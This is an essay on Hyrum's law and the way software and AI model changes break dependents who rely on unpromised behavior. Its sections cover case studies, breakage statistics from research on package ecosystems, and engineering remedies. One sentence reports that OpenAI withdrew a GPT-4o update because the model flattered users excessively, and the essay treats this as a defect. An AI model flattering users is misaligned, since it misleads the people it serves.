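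GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (2023) acknowledges that the company knew about Git's new default but didn't expect it to affect so many people. Git's developers didn't guarantee identical bytes, and GitHub had long held internally that it shouldn't either, but it hadn't always made this clear. Bazel's *GitHub Archive Checksum Outage* (2023) says the Bazel team had concluded from past discussions with GitHub that the checksums were guaranteed, and had recommended GitHub's archive links to its users. *How GitHub's upgrade broke Bazel builds* (2023) adds that a GitHub engineer had called the checksums unstable, while product managers and support staff had called them stable. It still calls relying on an undocumented guarantee a mistake, and counts this as at least the third such breakage for Bazel.

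Checking a download's checksum is good security practice, unlike charging the first person on a list, which is careless. Checking the archive before unpacking it, as Bazel does, is also safer than checking the contents afterward, because a malicious archive could exploit a flaw in the unpacking code. These users were sensitive to a harmless change in compression because they had been careful about security.

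As with DNS, somebody noticed the problem beforehand, three months before GitHub upgraded Git. In *git 2.38.0*, kpcyrd (2022) told Git's developers in October that people working on Arch Linux could no longer reproduce GitHub's archives with the new version. The Git developer Jeff King tried both compression methods and got identical results on a file listing the numbers from 1 to 1,000, but different results when the list went up to 10,000, so a test on a small file wouldn't have revealed the change. King also mentioned that many packaging projects break when GitHub's archives aren't identical byte for byte.

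GitHub reversed the change the same day. In February it promised to keep the archives identical for at least a year and to give six months' notice of any later change, except in a security emergency. It also added tests to catch such differences before release. Its documentation now includes the notice period, so GitHub has committed, at least for a while, to behavior it had meant to leave open. Bazel's rule authors began recommending archives that a project's maintainers upload themselves, which GitHub serves unchanged.

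Git's developers were less willing to make promises. In *git archive docs*, Bjarmason proposed going back to gzip by default and documenting that users had come to rely on stability that Git never promised. In *Stability of git-archive, breaking (?) the Github universe, and a possible solution*, however, carlson (2023) opposed any implied guarantee. He works at GitHub and contributes to Git in his own time, and one of his earlier fixes to the archive format had broken something that depended on it. He worried that a promise of identical compression could force Git to keep an old and possibly insecure compression library forever, and he preferred an explicit, versioned standard for the uncompressed archive. In an April 2026 message that Tso (2026) quotes in *Git generated tarballs and Debian*, carlson repeated that Git doesn't guarantee identical archives across versions.

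### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from the ChatGPT menu. GPT-4o had been the usual model there for more than a year. People who typed the same prompts into the same app got answers in a noticeably different style.

OpenAI made this change partly to simplify its menu of models, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained months earlier was too complicated. GPT-5 was meant to replace the menu with one system that adjusts its thinking time to each request. OpenAI also considered the new model better. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), its launch announcement, describes GPT-5 as less "effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. OpenAI regarded excessive agreeableness as a defect, and in April 2025 it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update within days because the updated model flattered users too much.

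Some users, however, had come to depend on GPT-4o's warmth or style. In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Huiqian Lai (2026) studied 1,482 social media posts from the protests and found two main kinds of dependence: some people had made the model part of their professional work, and others felt attached to it as a companion. Individual complaints grew into a collective protest partly because users had lost their choice of model without being asked. Posts from protesters can show what kinds of dependence existed, but not how common each was among ChatGPT's users.

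The contract covered almost none of this. OpenAI sold access to a service whose models it could change, and it had updated GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name. No document specified how warm the answers would be, and it would have been hard to write one that did. This case differs from the others in that OpenAI also removed a visible menu option, which is more like deleting a function than changing how it works. But for users who had never opened the menu, the behavior changed while the interface stayed the same.

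Within about a day, Altman announced that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even if GPT-5 performed better in most ways, and later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

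### Prompts that stop working

Software developers depend on language models too. A developer building a product on one writes a prompt and adjusts the wording until the answers are good enough. She may then write code that relies on the answers keeping a certain form. Neither the prompt nor the model's documentation fully specifies what the model will return.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same programming exercises to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. A major reason was that the June version often put formatting marks around its code. A person would hardly notice these marks, but a program that passed the whole answer to a compiler would fail. The result is good evidence that an update can break software built around the old format,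 but not that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that omit requirements their users care about. Models met an omitted requirement anyway about 41% of the time. But when the model or the prompt changed, underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse, and accuracy sometimes dropped by more than 20%. As with the billing script, the developer had tested only one of the behaviors that the prompt allowed.

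The same researchers found that writing longer lists of requirements didn't reliably fix the problem, because models have trouble following many instructions at once and some requirements conflict. This is easier for developers of ordinary software, since adding "oldest member first" to the documentation of `members(group)` doesn't make the rest of the documentation harder for the code to satisfy.

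Improving a model in ways its maker intended can also break existing prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warns developers that they may need to revise their prompts because the model follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, which tended to infer more of what the writer meant. A developer whose vague prompt worked because the old model inferred the right meaning now has to state that meaning explicitly. OpenAI lets developers request a dated version of many models, which postpones the problem until the company retires that version.

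### What the cases have in common

All four companies had reasonable motives. Google and Cloudflare were saving computing resources, GitHub was keeping its software up to date, and OpenAI was simplifying its product and replacing a model with one it thought better. The changes were also permitted, some more clearly than others. The C++ standard plainly leaves the order of ties open, while RFC 1034 can be read either way, GitHub's staff had contradicted each other, and OpenAI had hardly any contract covering behavior.

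None of the companies could have listed everyone who depended on the old behavior. But Vixie had described the DNS failure ten years in advance, and King had described the checksum failure three months in advance. Neither could have named the particular switches or builds that would fail, but a maintainer who took their warnings seriously could have tested for the problem or announced the change first.

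The outcomes differed mainly because of who could repair the dependent code. Google's engineers could run the affected tests and edit much of the code, so they fixed it and kept the faster sort. Cloudflare couldn't update other companies' switches, GitHub couldn't rewrite every build file, and OpenAI couldn't change its users' habits. All three learned about the damage from the people it affected and restored the old behavior within about a day. OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o, once few people were using it.

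## How often do such changes break something, and how far does the damage spread?

Cases like these attract attention because they went wrong, so they can't show how often changes go wrong. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing thousands of library releases and checking the programs that use them. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* brings together 97 of these studies, and one of its main conclusions is that far more programs are exposed to breaking changes than are broken by them.

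The review reports that API changes in Pharo, a programming language with its own collection of shared packages, potentially affected 61% of dependents, but only 5% reacted. That twelvefold gap doesn't show how many broke, because a program can fail without anyone repairing it, and programmers can adapt their code before it fails. For Java, the review reports that 14.78% of API changes break compatibility and that the median share of dependents affected is 2.54%. Dividing one figure by the other doesn't give the gap between exposure and breakage, because the first is a share of changes and the second is a share of dependents.

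The gap exists partly because most dependents don't use what changed, and partly because many don't upgrade. Among Apache's open-source projects, dependents ignored 69% of new releases. Skipping releases protects them for a while, but they miss bug fixes and security patches, and the changes pile up. According to the review, moving a Java program to the next version of a library breaks it in 4.35% of cases, while moving to the latest version breaks it in 11.58%.

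### How many dependents break?

The largest of these studies, *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021), examined 119,879 upgrades from one library release to the next on Maven Central, the Java repository. Their tool compared the compiled code of each pair of releases and listed every change that could stop a dependent from linking to the library. It then searched the dependents' code for uses of the changed parts. About 22% of the upgrades contained at least one breaking change, but only 1,237 of 15,701 randomly sampled dependents (7.9%) would have broken by upgrading.

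The risk varied with the version number. Many projects follow semantic versioning, a convention in which only a new major version, such as 3.0 after 2.4, may break dependents. Minor versions add features and patches fix bugs. Before version 1.0, anything may change. Ochoa and colleagues found that upgrades would break 16.8% of dependents before version 1.0, 11.7% at major versions, 7.8% at minor versions and 5.0% at patches. Version numbers therefore help predict breakage, but even a patch can cause it. Maintainers have become more careful about following the convention, and the share of minor and patch releases containing a breaking change fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

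The 7.9% is the risk when one dependent upgrades one library by one release. Most programs use several libraries, so they can break fairly often even though any one upgrade rarely breaks them. If a program upgraded ten libraries, each with an independent 7.9% chance of breaking it, the chance of at least one break would be 56%.

The pattern is similar in npm, the main repository of JavaScript packages. For *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023), Venturini, Cogo and colleagues picked 384 packages at random, with a median of nine direct dependencies each. They rebuilt the packages' past releases with the dependency versions available at the time and ran the tests. Of 3,230 releases, 1,276 failed, and the researchers investigated every failure by hand. Many had other causes, such as the package's own bugs or a web service that no longer existed, but changes in dependencies caused 450 failures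 (13.9% of releases) and affected 45 of the packages (11.7%) at least once. Only 2.6% of the dependencies caused any of these 450 failures.

### Changes that no compiler can catch

Ochoa and colleagues looked for *syntactic* breaks, in which maintainers delete something, rename it, or change its signature (the types of data it accepts and returns). A compiler or linker can detect these breaks but not behavioral ones.

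The `getTokenList` method described earlier shows why a compiler doesn't catch such changes. In *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots*, a program calls it through `StringTokenizer`, a class in the Java library commons-text, to split the text "apple,banana" into a list of products. The old version returns a copy and the new one returns a fixed-size list, but both declare the result as a `List<String>`, and Java lets programmers call `add` on anything of that type. Code that adds "cherry" to the result therefore compiles with either version but throws an exception when run with the new one. Reordering the list is worse, because with the new version it also reorders the library's internal data without causing an error.

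The program has a sensible test, which checks that the list contains two items, "apple" and "banana". It passes with both versions because it never changes the list. Another part of the program might try to change the list months later and fail while a customer is using the program.

Estimates of how many breaking changes are behavioral vary widely. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (Kong, Liu et al., 2024) found that 68.1% of 1,519 changes that npm developers had labeled as breaking were behavioral. *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (Lam, Dietrich and Pearce, 2020) counted 31 behavioral changes (40%) among the 77 breaking changes that Microsoft documented between two versions of its .NET platform. *Minimizing Breaking Changes and Redundancy in Mitigating Technical Lag for Java Projects* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2025) cites a study in which 80%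 of incompatibilities were syntactic. The npm and .NET samples contain only changes that developers recognized as breaking, so they omit the accidental breaks that Hyrum's law is mostly about. Even in the npm sample, the libraries' own tests missed 19% of the changes.

In *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications* (2024), Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues updated the dependencies of Java programs whose tests had been passing. In 2.30% of the updates, a change in a dependency's behavior made a test fail. Lu and colleagues built a tool that upgrades a program's dependencies while avoiding syntactic breaks, and ran it on 356 Java modules. Every module still compiled, but 12 (3.4%) failed their tests, mainly because a library's behavior had changed.

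| Study | What the researchers examined | What counted as breakage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochoa and colleagues | 15,701 Java dependents, each upgrading one library | Code would no longer link | 7.9% of dependents |
| Venturini and colleagues | Past releases of 384 npm packages | Installation or a test failed because of a dependency | 11.7% of packages |
| Jayasuriya and colleagues | Dependency updates in 8,086 Java programs | A test failed because behavior changed | 2.3% of updates |
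| Lu and colleagues | 356 Java modules, upgraded without syntactic breaks | A test failed | 3.4% of modules |

The last two results are best read as minimums, because tests miss a lot. The snapshot paper cites an experiment by Hejderup and Gousios, who planted faults in the dependencies of 262 Java projects. The projects' tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones. If tests caught real behavioral changes at the same rates, the true figure would be between 5% and 7% rather than 2.3%. This correction is rough because planted faults may be easier or harder to notice than real changes.

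The snapshot researchers made cruder changes, replacing whole library methods with code that returned nothing or zero. They replaced only methods that the dependents' tests ran, yet the tests missed 17 of the 158 replacements. In one case, a program that turns web tables into spreadsheets produced a file with missing rows and columns. Its test passed because it checked only that the conversion finished.

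Some behavioral changes produce no error. The review describes a new default setting in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, that raised one model's accuracy from 5% to 82% with no change to the user's code. A different change could have lowered accuracy, also without producing an error.

### How far does the damage travel?

In the review's figures, indirect dependencies (libraries that a program uses only through other libraries) cause most breakage in npm but not in Maven, although the review concludes that they do in both. Venturini and colleagues traced 37 of their 64 npm cases (57.8%) to an indirect dependency. In Maven, indirect dependencies were the largest single cause but accounted for only 20.36% of breakage. *Breaking-Good* (2024) reports a similar share for Java, 38 of 243 breaking updates (15.6%).

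Different upgrade habits may explain the contrast. By default, npm accepts new minor and patch releases, even of packages the programmer has never heard of. Java projects more often name an exact version, so they get a new release only when somebody decides to upgrade.

In both repositories, distant dependencies cause fewer breaks than close ones. Of the 64 npm cases, 27 came from a direct dependency and 30 from a dependency of a dependency. Six came from three steps away and one from four. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked what would happen if the indirect dependencies of 1,529 Java modules were updated to the latest versions. Changes two steps away would have broken 264 modules, while changes six steps away would have broken 10. They found no breaks beyond six steps, although some chains were nine steps long. Their method detects only syntactic breaks, so it can't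 show whether behavioral breaks decline as quickly with distance.

A change can also cause damage years later. In November 2015, the maintainers of an npm package called ember-cli-qunit changed the type of object that one function returned, and nothing broke. Almost three years later, the maintainers of another package, broccoli-plugin, tightened its input checks, which then rejected those objects. Users could no longer install a charting package that depended on both. Tests in 2015 could not have revealed the problem, because the stricter check did not exist yet.

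How long a break lasts depends on who fixes it. Maintainers who caused a break took a median of 7 days to fix it. Maintainers of packages between the source of the break and the affected dependent took 4 days, often by going back to an older version. Dependents who had to fix the break themselves took 134 days. Seven of the 64 breaks had not been fixed.

### Which way are the estimates wrong?

Most studies count changed signatures. Of the 21 studies in the review that classify breaking changes by kind, 18 cover syntactic changes and only 9 cover behavioral ones, so estimates of total breakage are too low. Ochoa and colleagues' tool errs slightly in the other direction, because it counts a change as breaking when it can't tell whether the change matters. In a trial with 345 small programs, it raised only five false alarms and missed two real breaks.

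Relying on tests also makes the estimates too low, because tests can be weak or missing. Of the 987,595 npm packages with dependencies, only about half had a test script that Venturini and colleagues could consider running. But a failing test doesn't always mean harm. When Google changed `std::sort`, many tests failed only because they had recorded a particular order of tied elements, which may not have mattered to anyone.

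None of these studies covers private programs, so their counts of broken programs are certainly too low, but their percentages could be too high or too low. A bank may upgrade more cautiously than a hobbyist, while a billing script written in an afternoon may have no tests and no maintainer. Such scripts rarely appear in public repositories.

Two other features of the studies make the problem look bigger than it is. Several calculate what would happen if dependents upgraded, but many dependents never do. The studies also count changes that violate a library's contract together with changes the contract allows. Deleting a documented method violates the contract, so Hyrum's law isn't needed to explain the resulting failures. Venturini and colleagues couldn't separate the two kinds of change because npm packages rarely come with a precise specification. Nobody has a good estimate for permitted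 changes alone.

It is also unclear how much of the low breakage rate is due to maintainers' skill. Ochoa and colleagues suggest that maintainers make breaking changes in the parts of a library that dependents are less likely to use. But other research in the review found that popular methods break about as often as unpopular ones, perhaps because maintainers don't know which are popular. That would mean most changes are harmless mainly because most of the interface is rarely used. On average, other libraries never call 87% of a Maven library's public methods. The disagreement matters when applying these rates to a less careful process. All the figures describe releases that maintainers chose to publish, usually after some testing, so changes made without that care could do more damage.

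The true rate of breakage is probably higher than the measured rate. Even at twice the measured rate, most upgrades would break nothing in most dependents.

### Is the damage unbounded?

"Unbounded" can mean at least three things when applied to the consequences of a software change, and the evidence differs for each.

A program's contract doesn't show how far the damage from a change can spread. Lam and colleagues describe a change to fontconfig, a library that Firefox uses to choose fonts. The new version rejected empty filenames. The documentation didn't specify whether they were allowed, so the maintainers couldn't have learned from it whether the change would affect a major browser or nobody. Firefox had been using empty filenames, and its fonts stopped displaying properly. The maintainers then restored the old behavior and documented it.

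Maintainers can still learn something about the consequences of a change. Lam and colleagues quote the Java developer Martin Buchholz, who wrote that "every change is an incompatible change" and added that a risk/benefit analysis is always required. The information for that analysis has to come from outside the contract, for instance from running dependents' tests or searching their code.

"Unbounded" can also mean that the chain of dependents has no known end. This is true only in a limited sense, because there are finitely many programs and the damage in package repositories usually stops within a few steps. But the researchers started from a package that broke and worked back to the cause. They didn't check who used the broken package or what those people did with its output. If a firm downloads a spreadsheet and charges whoever is in row one, the firm is part of the chain but appears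 in no repository. Nobody knows how much longer the real chains are than the measured ones.

A change can do widespread damage even through a short chain of dependencies. When the maintainers of socket.io, a popular npm package, replaced a list with a different kind of object, they broke karma, a tool that runs tests in web browsers. The problem lasted one day, and karma had about 146,000 downloads in that time.

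The studies give little support to the strongest meaning, that the harm has no maximum size. Most upgrades harm nobody. When one breaks a Java program, the median number of places to repair is between three and six, depending on the type of release. Dependents can often go back to the previous version while they wait for a fix. Even Cloudflare's reordering of DNS records, which affected networks around the world, lasted less than a day.

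However, these studies count breaks without measuring how much harm they cause. A failed build counts once whether it wastes ten minutes or a week, and it is a fairly safe kind of failure because it stops the program before it can do anything. A broken billing script can charge the wrong customers before anyone notices, and restoring the old code doesn't return the money. The harm depends on what the dependent program controls, which a library's maintainers often don't know. They can reasonably expect a typical change to do little or no harm, and to be able to undo it if it does, but they can't rule out something much worse, and the existing data are too limited to estimate how likely that is.

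## How do engineers keep unpromised behavior changeable?

Maintainers can't warn everyone who depends on a behavior before changing it, because they don't know who most of them are. They can instead discourage reliance before it forms, search for it before a release, limit the damage from any they miss, or give up some of their freedom to change the behavior. Engineers usually combine these methods, since each misses cases that another catches.

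### Varying the behavior on purpose

A hash table lets a program find stored entries quickly by using a formula to turn each key, such as a customer's name, into a number that determines the entry's slot. Programs usually list the entries slot by slot, so the order depends on the formula and the size of the table. Maintainers don't promise this order because they expect to change the formula. Researchers find faster ones, and the Google book adds that a predictable formula makes it easier for attackers to slow a program down by sending it many keys that land in the same slot.

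According to Java's documentation, a `HashMap` has no guaranteed order. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021) explains that in practice the order stayed the same for years and changed only with some major Java versions. A company upgrading all its code might find thousands of places that relied on the old order, mostly by accident. For example, a programmer may have written a test that expects three entries in the order they happened to come out.

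Google could ask each team to repair its code, but new mistakes would build up before the next upgrade. JUnit's maintainers, whose users' tests had failed under Java 7, promised the Java 6 order. Two Google engineers, Kurt Kluever and Martin Buchholz, instead changed the company's copy of Java so that each run of a program mixes a random number, called a seed, into the formula that determines the order. The order stays fixed during a run but changes in the next, and an engineer can set the seed by hand to reproduce a bug. This change also broke tests, but the affected teams had to fix them only once.

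An ordinary test checks only the current implementation's behavior, but with a random order, each run can check a different behavior that the contract allows. If `members(group)` had shuffled the names, the billing script would have charged the founder of a three-person group about a third of the time, and the chance of five correct runs in a row would have been 1 in 243. The script's developers would almost certainly have noticed the problem while writing it, and the maintainers of `members(group)` wouldn't have needed to know that the script existed.

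The programming language Go has randomized the order in which programs loop over its hash tables, called maps, since version 1 in 2012. A maintainer explained that Go uses only enough randomness to stop people from depending on the order, so that the developers can replace the implementation later. For a time it used too little, and a programmer reported to Go's developers that his order-dependent test had passed every time and that he had noticed the mistake only by accident. Symonds (2014), in *runtime*, added a test to check that the order varies, although Go's specification doesn't require this.

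Python's developers instead turned an unpromised behavior into a guarantee. They had turned on hash randomization by default in 2012, but version 3.6 brought a new design for dictionaries, Python's hash tables, that saved memory and happened to keep entries in the order in which programs added them. In the release notes, quoted in *Python 3.7* (2018), the developers called this an implementation detail that "should not be relied upon", but said they hoped to guarantee it after a few releases. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2017), explained in *Guarantee ordered dict literals in v3.7?* that they had hesitated because of other implementations of Python, whose maintainers had since reported that they could keep the order too. That December he ruled that "Dict keeps insertion order", and the guarantee took effect in the next release, version 3.7.

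In the same thread, Coghlan (2017) reported a drawback of the promise: the developer of MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, would have to choose between a guaranteed order and fast lookups with his existing design. Python's developers later disagreed about whether they had given in to users who already relied on the order or had wanted the feature themselves. Either way, a promise makes sense when users find the behavior useful and maintainers gain little from being free to change it.

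### Shuffling inside compilers

LLVM is a collection of compiler tools that many programming languages share. If its code depends on the order of a hash table, the same source code can produce different programs from one build to the next. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* describes several defenses. In builds with extra checks turned on, LLVM mixes the memory address of one of its functions into every hash value. Operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses to hinder attackers, so the address differs in each run and provides a random seed with almost no extra computation. Other builds use a fixed number as the seed.

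A separate setting makes LLVM iterate through some hash tables backward. Reversal always changes the order of any two entries, which a random shuffle does only half the time. The setting led developers to at least three fixes in 2026. LLVM's developers can also shuffle a list just before sorting it, so that the order of tied elements varies between runs. Google used this technique in its `std::sort` migration, and LLVM's C++ library offers it as an option that is off by default. LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization* warns that the shuffling takes extra computing time and makes results hard to reproduce unless the user fixes the seed.

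When a program adds an entry to a hash table, the table sometimes has to move its contents, which invalidates any saved pointers into it. *Performance Tip of the Week #93* (Kennelly, 2025) describes C++ test builds at Google that reject such pointers after any addition that *could* have moved the contents, even if it didn't. Engineers can then change when the table grows without breaking code that worked only because the contents happened not to move.

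Unpromised behavior is easier to keep changeable if engineers plan for it from the start. Google introduced a hash function called GoodFastHash with a comment in the code that it might change. Programmers relied on its output anyway, both in tests and in live systems that stored the results as cache keys, and this held back improvements. Its successor used a random seed from the beginning, and engineers have since replaced the whole function several times. But when they moved existing code to a new kind of hash table, they couldn't randomize everything at once. They converted the tables whose tests passed or could be fixed, kept a list of permitted exceptions, and blocked new uses of the old kind.

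Go 1.6 introduced a sorting method that was 10–20% faster but ordered equal elements differently, and at least a dozen tests failed at Google. Go's developers considered a proposal to put equal elements in random order so that future changes would surprise nobody. Rob Pike, one of the language's designers, found it distasteful to punish all users mildly to expose some people's bugs. The developers eventually decided it was too late to randomize the order, and regretted not doing so when they introduced the sort function.

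Randomness can also make programs slower. Google's new hash tables vary their order partly by using their own memory addresses, so copying a table requires recalculating where every entry belongs. Kennelly considers the randomness worth the slowdown, but advises engineers to obscure only the details they are likely to want to change.

### Sending values that mean nothing

The same method can keep a protocol changeable. When a browser connects to a server using TLS, which encrypts most web traffic, it sends lists of the features it supports, and the server must ignore any entry it doesn't recognize. A server that mistakenly rejects unknown entries still works with every existing browser, because none of them sends any, so the mistake can spread unnoticed. If a browser adds a new feature to its list years later, it can't connect to any of these servers.

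*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes the remedy. It reserves meaningless values, 16 for most types of list, and lets browsers insert some at random. Correct servers ignore these values, while faulty ones fail at once, when their makers can still fix them easily. The values are spread out to discourage programmers from writing a rule that ignores only them, and the standard forbids servers from treating them differently from other unknown values.

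Randomizing too often can hide faults. If a browser picks new values for every connection, a faulty server may fail only sometimes, and an automatic retry can mask the failure. Benjamin therefore suggests keeping the positions fixed for a period such as one software release, which tests fewer cases but exposes their faults more reliably. The choice still has to be random, because a recognizable pattern could help outsiders identify a browser or even a user.

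### Can people rely on the randomness?

Random behavior is observable too, so Hyrum's law should apply to it. The Google book reports that some programs use the order of a hash table as an inefficient random-number generator and would break if the order became predictable. In *Random key from a map* (Bligh, 2016), a Go user asked how to pick a random entry from a map. One reply recommended taking the first entry, but another objected that the random order was an implementation detail.

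The advice was also bad, because Go varies the order without making every entry equally likely to come first. In one version, a map with two entries had eight slots. Go started at a random slot and moved forward to the next entry. If the entries sat in the first two slots, seven of the eight starting points led to the first entry and only one led to the second. In a 2024 discussion, Go's developers were still asking whether they should encourage people to pick entries this way.

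Programs can also rely on the absence of randomness. A cache saves a result and returns it when the same request comes again. If a database such as ClickHouse sorts data and caches the result, randomly ordered ties make identical data look different, so the cache finds fewer matches. The program still gives correct answers, but more slowly. A sort that keeps ties in their original order prevents this.

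The objection is correct, but the method still works because maintainers can change the formula, which is what they wanted to be free to do. People who rely on a random order only prevent maintainers from removing the randomness. Maintainers seldom want to remove it, but they sometimes do, as when Python's developers later made the order predictable.

### Running the dependents' tests

Maintainers who can run other people's tests can directly find behavior that those people already rely on. At Google, the Beyoncé Rule makes this practical by requiring teams to put tests for whatever they rely on into the company's common system. Tests kept elsewhere don't satisfy the rule. Without it, an infrastructure engineer would have to find every affected team and ask how to run its tests, which, according to *Software Engineering at Google*, is feasible with a hundred engineers but impractical at the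 company's current size.

The company learned this from a compiler upgrade in 2006. It had several thousand engineers and hadn't changed compilers for about five years, so most of its code had been compiled with only one. Many accidental dependencies on that compiler had built up, and a team of mostly volunteers struggled to remove them. The team had neither the rule nor a common testing system, so it couldn't predict the upgrade's effects or be sure that nobody would blame it for failures. Later upgrades were easier, partly because code that has been through several compiler upgrades tends to stop depending on the details of any one compiler.

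Besides finding faults, the Beyoncé Rule makes each dependent responsible for declaring what it needs in a form that maintainers can check automatically.

The developers of the programming language Rust use a tool called Crater for the same purpose. It builds a large collection of public Rust packages with two versions of the compiler, runs their tests, and compares the results. Many packages fail for unrelated reasons, but those fail with both versions, so the developers can concentrate on packages that pass with the old compiler and fail with the new one. A full run can take days, so they save it for new releases and risky changes.

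Crater can test packages without their authors' agreement, but the Rust developers still have to decide who should repair a failure. They may drop the change, make it less disruptive, or send the package a fix. Crater can't reach private code, and neither Google nor Rust can detect reliance on behavior that no test exercises. That gap is large, since the Java tests described earlier caught only about half of the faults that researchers planted in direct dependencies.

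### Releasing gradually

A gradual release, often called a canary release, first exposes a small share of users or machines to a change. Engineers watch for errors, then extend the release if all seems well or restore the old version if it doesn't. This limits the number of dependents that break before anyone notices.

The small first stage of a gradual release can easily miss the few users who depend on a behavior. Suppose a program has 100,000 users and 1 in 10,000 relies on some behavior, so changing it would break something for about ten of them. A release to 1% of users reaches 1,000 people, and the chance that it includes at least one of the ten is about 10%. A release to 10% of users raises that chance to about 65%. Waiting longer at each stage doesn't help if the affected users aren't in the group.

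Engineers also need a signal that something is wrong. Cloudflare released its DNS change in stages, but the change had reached 90% of servers before the company declared an incident. The maintainers of `members(group)` would find a problem even harder to detect, because their servers would report no errors while the billing script charged the wrong people. While old and new versions run side by side, they can also produce different results, as Google's engineers feared with their new sort.

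Monitoring can also reveal misuse before a change. When a C++ program releases a piece of memory, it can supply the size, which saves work but corrupts data if the size is wrong. Checking every size would cancel the saving. According to Kennelly, Google's memory manager, TCMalloc, checks sizes in test builds and on a small sample of memory in live systems, where it finds mistakes that tests missed.

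### Freezing what users notice

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and nearly every program on it depends on the kernel. For about two decades, its creator, Linus Torvalds, has enforced a rule that a new kernel must not break what users were doing with the old one. *Handling regressions*, in the kernel's documentation, collects his explanations. He wants people to upgrade without worrying. Before he was strict about this, developers would fix one computer and break another, so the kernel never became reliable.

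Torvalds applies the rule even when a user relied on a bug or on something the manual warned against. In 2019 he reverted a change that worked as intended, because its more efficient use of storage had exposed an old bug elsewhere and stopped a user's upgrade from working. But he lets developers change any interface as long as nobody notices. Developers therefore have to preserve only the behavior whose loss disrupts somebody's work, and they often discover which behavior that is when a user complains.

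They then fix the problem or "revert and rethink", usually within a week. Torvalds sees reverting partly as a kindness to maintainers, because it lets them work out a better solution without people pestering them. He allows a few exceptions, such as serious security holes and problems that users report only years later, when others have come to rely on the new behavior.

Under Google's rule, an infrastructure team isn't at fault for breaking a dependent that had no test. Torvalds, by contrast, treats a failing test as only a warning, but he holds that a complaint from a real user obliges the kernel developers to act. In older remarks that Leemhuis (2026), in *[PATCH v1] docs* reorganized for the documentation, Torvalds says that whoever broke something has to fix it.

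A dispute in 2026 showed how much trouble this can cause. Restartable sequences, or rseq, are a kernel feature that helps programs work quickly with data belonging to one processor. The kernel writes the processor's number into a small area of the program's memory. Under the contract, programs may read this number but not change it, and the kernel updates it when the program moves to another processor. In practice, the kernel rewrote it far more often. TCMalloc's developers took advantage of this by storing their own data over the number. When the kernel overwrote that data, TCMalloc could detect that the program had been interrupted.

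The unnecessary rseq updates went unnoticed until the standard C library, glibc, began using rseq, and they then slowed some programs by up to 15%. Linux 6.19 removed them. The change kept every promise in the contract but broke TCMalloc. Zijlstra (2026), in *[REGRESSION] rseq*, pointed out that the misuse had been documented as wrong and that a debugging option would have caught it. In the same thread, Gleixner (2026) preferred to declare that this was not a regression.

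Torvalds disagreed. He blamed the kernel code for allowing the trick and defended the users who found it, saying "If it works, it's not stupid". Weimer (2026) objected that TCMalloc's trick also stops every other library in the same program from using rseq, so protecting TCMalloc hurts those libraries.

The developers restored the old behavior, including all of its performance overhead, and added a faster mode (Gleixner, 2026). In the second change, Gleixner explains that programs that register the original 32 bytes of memory get the old behavior, while those that register more get the faster mode. In that mode, the kernel stops any program that alters the protected fields, which should prevent the same trick from spreading again.

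Programs with older versions of glibc did nothing wrong, but they also register 32 bytes, so they stay in the slow mode and can't use newer features. In *[patch 00/10] rseq* (Gleixner, 2026), Gleixner complained that the decision lets a single uncooperative dependent hold a whole ecosystem hostage. His complaint is reasonable, because the kernel rule applies regardless of how one user's benefit compares with the drawbacks for everyone else. The rule's advantage is that users don't have to justify keeping the behavior they depend on each time they upgrade.

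### Version numbers and deadlines

The two rseq modes are an example of versioned behavior, in which maintainers keep the old behavior for existing dependents and offer the new one to those who ask for it. Library maintainers more often publish a new version and let dependents choose when to upgrade. They can use the version number to warn that an upgrade may break something, though even patches sometimes break programs. Maintainers choose the number based on what they believe they changed, so it gives no warning about behavior they didn't know anyone used. If maintainers treated every observable difference as breaking, nearly every release would need a new major number, and dependents could no longer use it to tell which upgrades need care.

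Dependents can also avoid surprises by keeping their own copy of a library's code. But the Google book points out that when many projects do this, somebody has to find and fix each copy after a security flaw is discovered.

A deprecation period gives dependents time to stop using something before it disappears. This works better for a documented function, which maintainers can name and search for, than for an accidental ordering. The book describes the usual approach as announcing that the old version will disappear on a set date, such as August 15th. As more teams depend on more components, they spend more time meeting such deadlines, and missing even one can disrupt more of the company. Google's Churn Rule, adopted in 2012, requires infrastructure teams to move internal users to the new version themselves or make the update compatible. A few experts can then learn the problem once and apply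 the solution everywhere, instead of each user learning it from scratch.

The Beyoncé Rule requires dependents to write tests that reveal what they need. The Churn Rule complements it by making maintainers do most of the work of adapting dependents' code to a change. Outside a single company, maintainers can rarely edit that code, so they have to give notice and hope that the right people read it.

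### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What maintainers need to know about dependents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the behavior | Nothing, if they start before anyone relies on it; otherwise, what will break when they start | Behavior they didn't vary, and reliance on the variation itself |
| Run dependents' tests | Where the code is and how to run its tests | Private code and untested reliance |
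| Release gradually | Nothing in advance, but they need a signal when something fails | Rare dependents, silent failures and harm they can't undo |
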